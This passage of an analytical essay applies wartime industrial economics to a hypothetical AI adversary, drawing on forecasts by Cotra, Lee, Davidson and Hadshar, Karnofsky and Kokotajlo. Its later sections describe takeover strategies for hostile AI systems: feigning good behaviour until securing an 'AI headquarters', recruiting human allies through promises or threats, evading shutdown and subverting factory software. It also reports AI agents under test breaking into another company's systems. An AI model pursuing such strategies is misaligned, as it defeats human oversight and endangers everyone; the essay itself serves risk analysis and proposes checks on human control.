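Other delays worked in the attackers' favour. Money spent on a shipyard in 1941 produced ships in 1943, and armies took time to train and transport. The Allies landed in Normandy 30 months after Pearl Harbor. Germany and Japan had longer to exploit their conquests than the spending figures suggest, but neither used the time to build an economy that could compete.

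### Economies that bend before they break

An attacker facing a defender that will outgrow it might try to slow the build-up by blockade or bombing. The economist Mancur Olson argued, in Harrison's summary in Broadberry and Harrison, that such campaigns often disappointed because no particular good is essential. Only certain uses are, and a country can usually meet those in several ways.

The standard example is ball bearings, which almost every vehicle and machine contained. Between August and October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's supply. German war production hardly changed. Olson found that many machines had been using ball bearings where plain bearings would do, so manufacturers switched and kept the remaining ball bearings for uses that needed them. Germany also moved workers and machines from other industries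 to rebuild the lost capacity at dispersed sites.

Food in Britain followed the same pattern. Before the war Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat, fats, butter, cheese and sugar, and Germany meant to starve it with submarines. By 1942 food imports had fallen to about half their rate in the first nine months of war. British farmers doubled their output of wheat and potatoes by 1943, and people ate less meat and more bread and potatoes, which the government never rationed during the war. Average consumption fell from about 3,000 calories a day to 2,800.

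Substitution works best in a rich country, which has many uses of each commodity that it could give up, and when some of the supply still gets through. Olson gave Germany's synthetic oil in 1944 as a case where it failed. The plants were already a substitute for imported oil. Germany lost Romania's oilfields in August, and repeated bombing then pushed the plants' output below what the armed forces were consuming, leaving no other source to switch to.

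Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, adds that such campaigns are slow to build. He measured how long each took to reach 10 percent and 50 percent of its eventual total.

| Campaign | Months to 10% | Months to 50% | Length of war (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German attacks on shipping, First World War | 14 | 33 | 52 |
| German attacks on shipping, Second World War | 10 | 31 | 68 |
| Allied bombing of the German economy | 47 | 60 | 68 |

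In the Second World War, German attacks on shipping reached their halfway mark in the spring of 1942, after America had entered the war. These figures count ships sunk and bombs dropped, and the damage to fighting power came even later. A weaker attacker is therefore unlikely to delay parity much through economic warfare unless it starts with a large submarine or bomber force, which few weaker attackers could afford.

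Resilience also protects a blockaded attacker. Germany survived the blockades of both world wars for years because its civilians absorbed most of the loss. The British bombing survey compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped. It found that total output in the bombed towns fell short by 13.7 per cent but war production by only 6 per cent, with civilian industry absorbing the rest of the loss.

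Harrison argues that this cushion eventually wears out and the damage then appears suddenly. After September 1944 the Allies concentrated on the German railways, which carried the coal and parts that every workaround depended on, and war production collapsed within months. The evidence for the timing is thin because it rests on about ten monthly figures from a period when Allied armies were also entering Germany. But the argument explains how a country can seem unaffected by economic pressure for years and then fail quickly.

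A long war also weakens an attacker's economy even without a blockade. Based on Harrison's figures, lower home production accounts for about 73 per cent of the fall in Germany's calorie supply between 1913 and 1917, and lower imports account for the rest. Farms produced less because the army had taken their men and horses and war industry had taken their chemicals.

### Isolation and risky strategies

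Slow economic pressure can still provoke a quick attack. Harrison suggests that the League of Nations' threat of sanctions in the 1930s, though meant to deter, gave Germany and Japan the impression that their opponents were economically strong but militarily weak, and so should be attacked before their economic strength took effect. He concludes that economic threats need military force behind them.

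*Desperate Measures* describes how isolation might push a country already at war towards riskier plans. Shortages can rule out slower strategies, because a country with one year's fuel cannot carry out a plan that takes three years. Shortages can also push leaders towards risk if they come to believe that their people will forgive the hardship only after a great victory. *Desperate Measures* identifies two kinds of plan as especially risky. A "Hail Mary", named after a desperate long pass in American football, has a very small chance of success. A "Shoot the Moon", named after a move in the card game Hearts, leaves a country much better off if it succeeds completely and worse off if it falls even slightly short.

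The study treats Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign of 1917 and its invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 as cases of the second kind. In late 1940 Hitler could also have built a fleet to invade Britain, expanded the submarine war or attacked British positions in the Mediterranean, but the blockade left him too little time for any of these.

This explains the hurry of 1941 fairly well, but not the choice of target. In 1940 the Soviet Union sold Germany almost 900,000 tonnes of grain and more than 650,000 tonnes of oil, and the invasion closed the largest gap in the blockade. A leader concerned only with supplies would have had a strong reason to keep buying. According to the study, ideology and fear of Soviet power also influenced Hitler, and his motives are hard to separate. Both of its detailed cases are German, and it does not compare them with a similar country that had access to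 trade, so it cannot show how much isolation increases a government's willingness to take risks.

### What the statistics show

Statistical studies cover many more wars, though in less detail. *How Initiators End Their Wars* (Slantchev 2003) examines 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991. They lasted 14 months on average, but a few very long wars raise that figure, and half ended within 5.6 months. By then, the defender in the model above would have got only a third of the way to parity. Most wars end before the loser could have mobilised its economy, so industrial depth matters mainly in the minority that last.

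The initiators, the states that started the fighting, did reasonably well.

| Outcome for the initiator | Wars | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victory | 26 | 25 |
| Gains | 37 | 36 |
| Concessions | 30 | 29 |
| Defeat | 11 | 11 |

About three in five initiators gained something, but only a quarter won outright. Slantchev estimated how long each war should have lasted from what was known beforehand, such as the two armies' sizes and the terrain, and then tested whether this expected length predicted the result. He used expected rather than actual length because the result may have determined how long the war lasted. Initiators did worse in wars that were expected to last longer.

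By his estimates, a war between two armies of the same size would last about three times as long as one in which one side had almost all the soldiers, other things being equal. The initiator did better when it had the larger population and when it was losing fewer men than its enemy. Information from the battlefield mattered more than resources, so a state with fewer people could still do well if the fighting went its way.

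The method's predictions of how long wars would last were off by more than ten months on average, and one was too short by almost eight years. It classified the outcome correctly in 61 per cent of wars, compared with 36 per cent for always guessing "gains". It measured long-term resources by population, which is a poor guide to industrial strength, since by that measure China would have been stronger than Japan in 1937.

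In the article Slantchev published the following year, the explanation is that fighting teaches each side how strong the other is. Nakao (2022) models the same process in *Democratic Victory and War Duration*, assuming that an indecisive battle is more likely when the attacker is weaker than it thought. Suppose an attacker is 80 per cent sure that it is the stronger side, and that half of all battles will be indecisive if it is right and four-fifths if it is wrong. Its confidence should fall to 71 per cent after one indecisive battle, 61 per cent after two and just under half after three. An attacker that expected a quick victory therefore has reason to settle for less the longer the war goes on, even if the enemy has not yet built any new factories.

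Surprise seems to shorten wars less than attackers hope. Bennett and Stam (1996), in *The Duration of Interstate Wars, 1816–1985*, found that on average neither mobilisation nor strategic surprise had much effect on how long wars lasted. Strategy, terrain and military capabilities mattered more. They also found that wars are not "duration dependent", meaning that once these factors are taken into account, a war that has lasted two years is about as likely to end next month as one that has lasted two months. *Revisiting predictions of war duration* later corrected errors in the accuracy they had reported for their model, but confirmed that the model predicts better than a naive guess.

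This finding is evidence against relying on surprise to keep a war short. The attacks on the Soviet Union and Pearl Harbor both achieved surprise, and both began wars that lasted nearly four years. The finding does not contradict the parity model, which concerns who is stronger at a given date, not when the fighting stops. Surprise may also improve an attacker's chance of winning without shortening the war.

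Some weaker attackers have hoped that a democratic enemy would give up. Bennett and Stam (1998), in *The Declining Advantages of Democracy*, found some support for this hope in wars between 1816 and 1990. Democracies were more likely than autocracies to win early on, but after roughly 18 months autocracies, which were much less willing to quit, had the advantage. Nakao counted 33 wars fought by democracies up to 2007, of which the democracies won 20 of the 26 that ended within 18 months but only 3 of the 7 that lasted longer.

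The percentage is based on only seven long wars, so one different result would change it by 14 points. The sample is also skewed, because democracies tend to choose wars they expect to win quickly, and their long wars are mostly ones in which the original plan failed. Japan's hope that Americans would tire therefore had some basis in the general record, but the average was a poor guide to a country that had just been attacked and was growing stronger every month.

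The same selection problem affects any claim that quick wars succeed. If 100 attackers plan to win in six weeks and 50 do, the records will contain 50 short wars that went very well for the attacker and 50 longer ones that mostly went badly. Someone who looked only at the short wars would conclude that speed brings victory, although half the plans failed. Germany planned a quick war in 1914, but its war counts as a long one in the statistics.

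Countries that start wars have also become less likely to win them. Lindley and Schildkraut, using their own database, found that initiators won more than 70 per cent of the time before 1900 but only about a third of the time since 1945. They conclude that war has become dramatically less useful. If leaders start wars because they expect to win, most who have started one since 1945 misjudged their chances. Lindley and Schildkraut's figures are not directly comparable with Slantchev's, which separate victories from partial gains.

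Paul's six wars are a closer comparison for weaker attackers, but six is too few to give a success rate. Japan beat Russia in 1905. China drove American and allied troops out of North Korea but could not take the South. Egypt lost ground on the battlefield and then recovered Sinai by negotiation. Pakistan's attack in 1965 ended in a stalemate that left Kashmir divided as before, Argentina lost the Falkland Islands a little over ten weeks after seizing them, and Japan was ruined by 1945. The attackers that gained something had all fought for limited aims against enemies who decided that reversing the result was not worth a larger war.

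## Would an AI adversary lack an industrial base of its own?

Every attacker described so far had an economy of its own. In 1941 Japan had steelworks, shipyards and aircraft plants, though far fewer than the United States. Today's AI systems own no such plants. They run on chips in data centres that companies own and that people build, power and repair.

The hypothetical AI adversary is a group of AI systems, from one company or several, that act together against human control. If such a group ever existed, it would need many physical things.

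| Need | Work involved | Who does it today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Running and repairing power stations and grids | Power company staff |
| Working data centres | Replacing failed chips, cables and cooling equipment | Technicians and electricians |
| New chips | Mining quartz, making silicon wafers, etching circuits | Chip makers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, and their suppliers |
| Materials and transport | Mining, logging, moving goods | Miners, loggers, drivers and ships' crews |
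| Robots | Making motors, magnets, sensors and hands | Factories, mostly in China |

An AI adversary would need electricity much more urgently than new chips. A data centre that loses its electricity stops when its backup generators run out of fuel, typically after a day or two. The adversary would start with a large stock of chips but no supply of new ones, and chips wear out slowly. If 5 per cent failed each year, half would still work after 13 or 14 years.

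Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI takeover risk at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, thinks AI systems could get more out of existing hardware for a while. They might write more efficient code, or train smaller versions of themselves so that more copies fit on the same chips. She expects those gains to run out, after which growth would require new chips, buildings and power stations.

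### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone called a completely self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind them, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She offered it as a more concrete target than "artificial general intelligence", which people define so loosely that some already claim it exists.

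Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI system that could run a power station through robots does not count if people still run the power stations. She expects the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for to close fast, because chip makers and AI companies would race to automate any step that AI could do faster and more cheaply. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold them back for more than a couple of years.

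She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she described the steps she expects. Within a couple of years, AI systems could carry on AI research without people, if only slowly. A couple of years after that, they would matter more to the research than the human staff, and within another year people would only get in the way. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, leaving mostly the work of installing them widely and building enough robots. The ten-year date depends on all of these steps going roughly to plan. The last step requires mines and factories as well as software, and sceptics doubt it most.

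AI systems would most need to be self-sufficient if they killed everyone, because otherwise they would soon stop running. But Cotra thinks it plausible that they could seize and keep control while people still did essential physical work for them.

### Robot hands and worn-out motors

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra debated this forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent, gave a median of about 50 years, and thought there was a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen. Neither forecast comes from a model, so the reasons behind them are more useful than the numbers.

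Humanoid robots are designed to use human tools and buildings, but Lee thinks they still lack good hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and fine control of force. Robots can dance fairly easily, he argues, but struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers do not yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, and so cannot collect the data to train a robot's touch. She also gave the usual reply, that self-driving cars make up for poor vision with radar and lidar, and robots could likewise combine other sensors.

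Cotra suspects that robots' brains are a bigger obstacle than their bodies. If she is right, better software could make robots useful without much redesign. One test is to have a person operate the robot remotely. If the person can do the job, the robot's body is good enough for it and the software is at fault. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, reports in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a remote human operator. That gives Cotra some support, but only for the jobs people have tried this way. The federation also lists reliable handling of objects among the things that still need work. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, cites a Stanford finding that AI-powered robots fail at nine in ten everyday tasks, but either their brains or their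 bodies could be the main cause.

Robot makers are working hard on hands. According to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*, a spin-off of the Chinese company AgiBot has made more than 15,000 robotic hands and now offers one with touch sensing over its whole surface. These are the company's own claims, and the number of hands made doesn't show what they can do.

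Lee puts even more weight on durability. A human body can work for decades, but a robot is not worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Durability also matters for self-sufficiency, because the robots would have to repair one another. Suppose a robot works 100 hours between breakdowns. If each repair takes 10 hours of robot labour, including making the spare parts, the fleet spends a tenth of its working time on repairs. At 50 hours per repair it spends half, and at 100 hours it does nothing else. If repairs take longer than that, the fleet shrinks.

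Factory trials have been short. Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China*, a Spanish article on China's lead in humanoids, describes eight AgiBot robots that loaded, moved and sorted devices beside a tablet production line around the clock for six days. That is an achievement, but the trial was too short to rule out a defect like Lee's faulty elbow.

Lee's favourite example is the company Starship, whose small delivery robots he saw working well on a university campus six years earlier. He expected them to be everywhere soon, but they are not, which he blames on reliability, maintenance and thin profits. Cotra could answer that AI systems seeking independence would need their robots only to work, not to make a profit. But until such systems controlled factories themselves, companies would decide how many robots to build, based partly on profit.

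### The people in the chip plant

Could AI systems run a chip plant after the staff had gone? Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

Cotra argued that companies will train AI systems on this tacit knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and that systems that learn quickly could do the job badly at first, then improve by trial and error. Lee doubted that automation would be profitable, since routine work in chip plants is probably automated already and the remaining workers are there to fix what goes wrong. Cotra replied that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC can supply, so anything that makes it easier to open new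 plants is valuable. Lee agreed that new plants would be profitable, but he was unsure that robots would help if the shortage was of expertise.

Wartime learning at Junkers offers some support for Cotra, since it continued despite heavy worker turnover. But Junkers never lost all its workers at once, and a bomber is much simpler to make than a modern chip.

Collier pointed out that chips also depend on thousands of more ordinary products, which nobody has much incentive to automate one by one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make these. Her forecast therefore depends on robots that can do almost any physical job, including jobs they have never done.

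### How many people would it take?

Cotra also asked about a weaker milestone, in which people still do some physical work but need no expertise because AI systems watch through head-mounted cameras and direct them through earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people it would take. Cotra wondered whether millions of robots and a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thought the number was far higher and at one point suggested tens of millions, because the jobs that robots cannot do are scattered. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile or up a particular telephone pole. If robots did 99 per cent of the work at 100,000 sites, and each site still needed one person for the rest, the system would need 100,000 people.

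Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the AI systems running today, and Lee did not object to the figure, but nobody has counted. Cotra would like researchers to identify the human jobs that the whole chain of production could not do without, and track the number of people needed over time. If that number fell to a few thousand, that many willing or coerced helpers could keep AI systems running against everyone else's wishes.

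Robots may not be the only route to an industrial base. Cotra thinks very capable systems might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee agrees this might happen eventually but thinks it could take decades. They disagree about how fast systems much smarter than people could invent radically new technology, and there is no track record to settle the question.

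### Factories that build factories

An adversary with a small industrial base could still be dangerous if the base grew fast enough. In the race model, an attacker whose output doubled every six months had no reason to hurry. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tried to estimate how fast automated industry could grow. They expect this growth to begin after AI starts taking over mental work, which is easier to automate than physical work. They also expect it to be slower at first than the improvement of AI itself, because building robots takes longer than copying software.

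In the opening stage, AI systems direct human workers, using cameras and microphones to coach each one and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers could become about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as office workers lost their old jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a tenfold gain in physical output. This looks optimistic, because ten times as many cars would need roughly ten times as much steel, which better instructions to workers would not supply.

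Robots then replace the human workers, and automated factories make the parts for more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimated how quickly the robot population could double at this stage, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour to control it. They used two methods:

- American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note has billions, evidently a slip.) If all that output went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.
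- A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, could do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories, and build them quickly, lengthens this to a year or two, and cheaper AI labour shortens it again.

They estimate a doubling time of about a year in the main text, but a few years at the end of the appendix. Both estimates assume that robots can already do every physical job as well as a person, an assumption Cotra and Lee disagree about.

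Growth would then speed up, because manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on data from other industries, that the robot population will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. The table shows how long the population would then take to double ten times, which is about a thousandfold increase.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Years, if the first takes one year | Years, if the first takes two years |
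| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Growth never speeds up | 10.0 | 20.0 |

Small changes in the assumptions change the estimate from two years to twenty. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They also extended their cost curves to the point where the Earth ran short of energy for robots, and their most aggressive case gave a doubling time of less than a second. Because the method can produce such a figure, it is a poor guide to the later stages of the process.

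The authors say they are not very confident in their methods or conclusions. They guess that raw materials will not limit growth, but accept that a single kind of equipment could delay everything else if its cost did not fall.

### How many robots are there?

The stock of industrial robots is growing far more slowly than that. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, the stock rose 9 per cent in 2025 to 5 million. At that rate it doubles in about eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, 354,000 of them in China, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a few movements beside a production line, and they need people to feed them parts and repair them.

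Humanoids are closer to what Cotra has in mind. The federation counted only about 7,000 sold in 2025, but its count is limited to robots taller than 140 centimetres for commercial and professional use, and some of the best-selling models are smaller. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* gives a broader count of 14,400 from Chinese makers alone, about 80% of the world total. Estimates for the first half of 2026 also vary. The IDC figure is from Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) and the others are from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

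| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | more than 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | more than 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |

The Chinese news report *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (IT之家, 2026) gives Counterpoint's next count, which brought shipments of humanoid robots for the first nine months of the year to more than 38,000. If makers ship 50,000 in all of 2026 and double their output every year, they will have made just over 100 million by the end of 2036, the lower of the two figures Lee suggested for replacing human workers. Meeting Cotra's date would therefore require a decade of unbroken doubling, which is not an impossible rate of growth, and robots that last and are worth having.

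Most of today's humanoid robots do little productive work. More than 60 per cent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, 13 per cent to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026). Carmakers were testing single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants, an official of the federation told Reuters (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*).

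The forecasts also deserve some caution. Reuters cites a Bank of America estimate of 90,000 humanoid robots for 2026. To reach that total, based on Counterpoint's count, makers would have had to ship 52,000 in the last three months of the year, more than in the previous nine months combined.

Production of robot parts and advanced chips is concentrated in a few countries. McKinsey estimates, according to Xataka, that China controls up to 90 per cent of the magnets in robots' rotary motors and about 40 per cent of precision bearings and sensors. Without Chinese parts, Tesla's Optimus robot would cost nearly three times as much. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan. AI systems that gained control of one country's industry would still have to trade with other countries for parts or learn to make them.

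### Three positions

An AI adversary could have one of three relationships to industry, which differ in who decides what the factories do and whether production would continue if people stopped coming to work.

| Position | Who decides | If the people stayed away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent on human industry | People | Production would stop |
| Working from inside human industry | AI systems, through people | Production would stop |
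| Owning an automated base | AI systems | Production would continue |

Today's AI systems depend on human industry. In her later post, Cotra suggests measuring dependence by how much output a sector would lose if nobody worked in it. In every major sector, the loss has always been 100 per cent. An adversary would have an automated base of its own only if the loss fell below 100 per cent in every sector its machines rely on at the same time. If a single mine or parts factory still stopped without people, the rest could eventually stop too.

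Cotra and Lee mostly agree on which numbers to watch: how many humanoids makers produce, what they cost, how long they run between repairs and how good their hands are. Lee pays particular attention to humanoids. If automation spreads mainly through specialised machines, he expects people to keep the last 1 per cent of the work, so the adversary would still need human workers.

It would be much harder to tell whether AI systems were working from inside human industry. A factory whose AI software orders the parts, sets the shifts and pays the suppliers looks the same whether or not the software serves its owners, and a worker following instructions through an earpiece could not easily tell either. To test who is in control, managers could check whether a person can still refuse an order, whether a human approves every payment, and whether the plant can run for a week with the AI systems switched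 off.

An AI adversary without its own industrial base would also need people to keep cooperating. Germany's experience in occupied Western Europe suggests that paying them would work better than threatening them. Paid orders kept factories busy there, while round-ups for forced labour drove workers into hiding.

Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows how easily the last few people could be replaced. Companies could find out by leaving a plant to run unattended, but a short trial would prove little because a plant can run for weeks on the spare parts in its storeroom. The trial would have to last until the robots needed parts made entirely by other robots.

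## Would an AI adversary have to win before human economies mobilise?

An attacker with fewer factories than its enemies usually does worse the longer a war lasts. Today's AI systems own no factories at all, so if they ever turned against people they might seem to be in Japan's position of 1941, only worse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI adversary would have little industrial depth.
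2. People would notice its attack and mobilise their economies.
3. Mobilised human economies would outproduce it.
4. Therefore it would have to win early or lose.

The argument leaves open whether AI systems would ever want to attack anyone. It also assumes that production would decide the war, as it did for Germany by 1945 but not for France in 1940.

### Cutting off the power

The first premise fits AI systems that depend on human industry, as today's do. If a power company cut off their data centres, the backup generators would last only a day or two. Japan went to war with about 18 months of oil, and its admirals still thought they had little time.

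If an AI adversary still depended on power and data centres that people controlled, they could defeat it without mobilising industry, because power companies and the data centres' owners could switch it off. The three years that the United States took to mobilise are therefore the wrong measure of how long such an adversary would have. It would lose as soon as people recognised the attack and agreed to disconnect it, which might take days or weeks.

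Wrecking the human economy would not help the adversary, because it would destroy its own supplies. The online essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that AI systems need a constant supply of electricity and people do not. An AI that could not replace human workers would still depend on a few data centres, which people could bomb, sabotage or shut down. If it openly built robots to replace those workers, people would probably notice and attack before it had finished.

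Disconnecting a hostile AI might be hard because the same machines might also be handling payments, deliveries and hospital records. If nobody knew which AI systems had turned hostile, the safe course would be to switch off all of them, which would be enormously disruptive. The philosopher Simon Goldstein adds in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that data centres may stand inside cities, so bombing them could kill large numbers of civilians. Cutting their power would avoid the need for bombing, but only if the people who controlled the power supply were willing to do it.

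### Gathering strength first

An adversary might also deal with its weakness before showing any hostility. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described how this could happen in a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He considered only whether AI systems could defeat people, not why they would want to.

Karnofsky started with the number of AIs. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. He assumed that training the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would take 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to pay for more computers,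 which would run more copies.

Copies in a company's data centre would still be easy to disconnect. Karnofsky therefore expects hostile systems to behave well until they have what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run computers and factories without much risk of shutdown. Human allies, recruited through promises or threats, could acquire the property in their own names. From there the systems could buy more computers, build more factories and recruit more people. He thinks outsiders might hesitate to attack a headquarters that had enough weapons and allies, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

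If this worked, the adversary would have some industrial depth by the time anyone tried to switch it off. One of several objections from readers of the essay was that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the copies. The reply was that a company able to fund a speculative project could probably raise as much again once it had succeeded, which seems right.

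A more serious doubt was whether the AI systems would cooperate. Even a small difference between the goals of two powerful systems might lead them to compete, which would give people time to respond. The reply beneath the essay was that systems built by very similar methods would probably resemble one another more than they resembled people, though this was far from certain. Karnofsky's scenario depends heavily on the systems cooperating. If half of them sided with their owners, the owners would have as many tireless workers as the attackers, and almost all of the factories.

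Another critic doubted that hundreds of millions of remote workers would be as useful as Karnofsky supposed. They could write software on their first day, but robots and weapons need prototypes, tests and redesigns, and each round takes time. Somebody would also have to divide up the work, which is already hard for a company with a thousand new employees.

But this critic thought the conclusion could hold with far fewer copies, because governments might provide the headquarters. Two countries racing to develop advanced AI would want to protect their research from spies and missiles, and might build isolated sites with their own power supply. An AI system inside one would be much harder for outsiders to disconnect. It would still depend on outside industry for new chips and spare parts, so the site would let it keep running for months or years instead of days, but not indefinitely.

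### Would people notice in time?

The second premise requires people to notice an attack and agree on a response. On 11-13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July. The intrusion involved no physical force. The agents were trying to do well on a security test, so an adversary that took care to hide might go unidentified for much longer than a week.

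Identifying who was responsible could matter as much as detecting the damage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times with different players. Acting as the president's senior national security advisers, the players first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

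The players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed, and a response suited to an attack by China was incompatible with one suited to terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought current capabilities were inadequate and that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so widely. They also noted that the government would depend on private companies for information about the AI and the affected networks.

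The designers of the exercise chose the week's delay and the extent of the spread, so neither is evidence of what would happen in reality. The exercise is better evidence of how officials would likely behave. Until they knew who was attacking, they could not choose a response, and a government that blamed China might mobilise against the wrong enemy.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He argues that in civil wars and revolutions, people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. One reader replied that people facing an AI takeover would also start fighting quickly, and that they would have more reason to unite than the sides in a civil war because almost everyone would lose from a takeover. The same reader admitted that humanity has a mixed record of cooperating against common dangers. Germany's neighbours in 1939 and 1940, for example,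 shared a danger, but Germany still defeated most of them separately.

Countries can start to mobilise before anyone attacks them, as the United States did before Pearl Harbor. An AI adversary that caused alarm while gathering strength could prompt early mobilisation, so it would have to grow without attracting attention. That would be difficult if growing meant building mines, power stations and chip plants.

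### Would mobilised people outproduce it?

If AI systems depended on people, the third premise would be true almost by definition, since people would have all the factories. The premise becomes doubtful once AI systems help run the factories. Karnofsky suggests that the AI systems people relied on for help might side with the attackers. A government could then order its industry to make weapons and find that the software scheduling production no longer did what managers asked.

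Cotra measures AI dependence by how much output a sector would lose if nobody worked in it. A complementary measure is how much output a factory would lose if its managers switched off every AI system. Most factories today would probably lose very little. If the loss rose to 80 per cent, people could mobilise only the remaining fifth of output without the adversary's cooperation.

Outproducing an enemy also matters less if the enemy's weapons are far better. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, illustrated this in an August 2019 essay by imagining that the whole of Germany as it was in 1939 suddenly appeared in 1910. He guessed that this Germany would be about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, where a 400-point lead gives a player about a 90 per cent chance of winning.

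A commenter objected that the Germany of 1939 would soon lose its ability to make war in 1910, because it relied on foreign trade that did not exist then and Tsarist Russia could not have sold it what the Soviet Union did.

Kokotajlo replied that Germany would conquer western Europe before its own economy collapsed and could then use the resources there. If that failed, he argued, Germany could reorganise its economy in a year or two and conquer the world afterwards. The commenter answered that Germany also lacked the fuel and ammunition reserves for such a conquest. In the commenter's view, Europe would fall as fast as the German tanks arrived, but the tanks would run out of petrol, and the industry of 1910 could not make enough fuel or steel of the right quality to keep the army going. Kokotajlo conceded that he might be wrong and called himself "just an armchair general".

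The campaign of 1940 partly supports Kokotajlo on western Europe, since most of the army that beat France relied on horses, which the Europe of 1910 could have fed. The imaginary Germany would also have kept its coal mines and synthetic-oil plants. The commenter is more convincing about what would happen next. Germany's conquests paid for only about a quarter of its war even though the conquered economies were as modern as its own, and those of 1910 could not have supplied parts for its aircraft.

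An AI adversary might have the same trouble with chips. If it won quickly but the fighting stopped Taiwan's advanced chip plants, ordinary factories elsewhere could not replace them. The adversary would have more time than the tank crews, though, since a tank uses up its petrol in a day and most chips last for years. Electricity is the closer equivalent of petrol, and almost any industrial country can produce it as long as someone runs the power stations.

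In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo explained a mistake he had later found in a different part of his argument. He defined a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as a large enough advantage, in technology and other things, to achieve complete world domination. He had argued that a technological lead of 30 years was probably enough for this during and after the Industrial Revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be enough.

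Kokotajlo had overlooked that a lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose the world makes 100 important discoveries a year and one company holds 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If the pace rises to 1,000 discoveries a year and the company still holds 300, it is less than four months ahead. By Kokotajlo's rule, it would need a three-year lead at that pace, or 3,000 discoveries.

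He concluded that a leader would struggle to keep its advantage unless it made a large share of the discoveries itself, and guessed that 30 per cent of the important research would probably be enough. A commenter on the review added that a lead in software has to become something outside software before it can threaten a state.

An AI adversary with better technology might therefore still face time pressure. If its lead were shrinking, it would have the same reason to hurry as Japan's navy had in 1941.

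### Avoiding a contest of production

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion could still be wrong, because an attacker can win without outproducing anyone. The French arms industry became irrelevant in June 1940 when the government asked for an armistice. An AI adversary might try to kill or disable so many people that nobody could mobilise, or to gain control of the governments that would order mobilisation.

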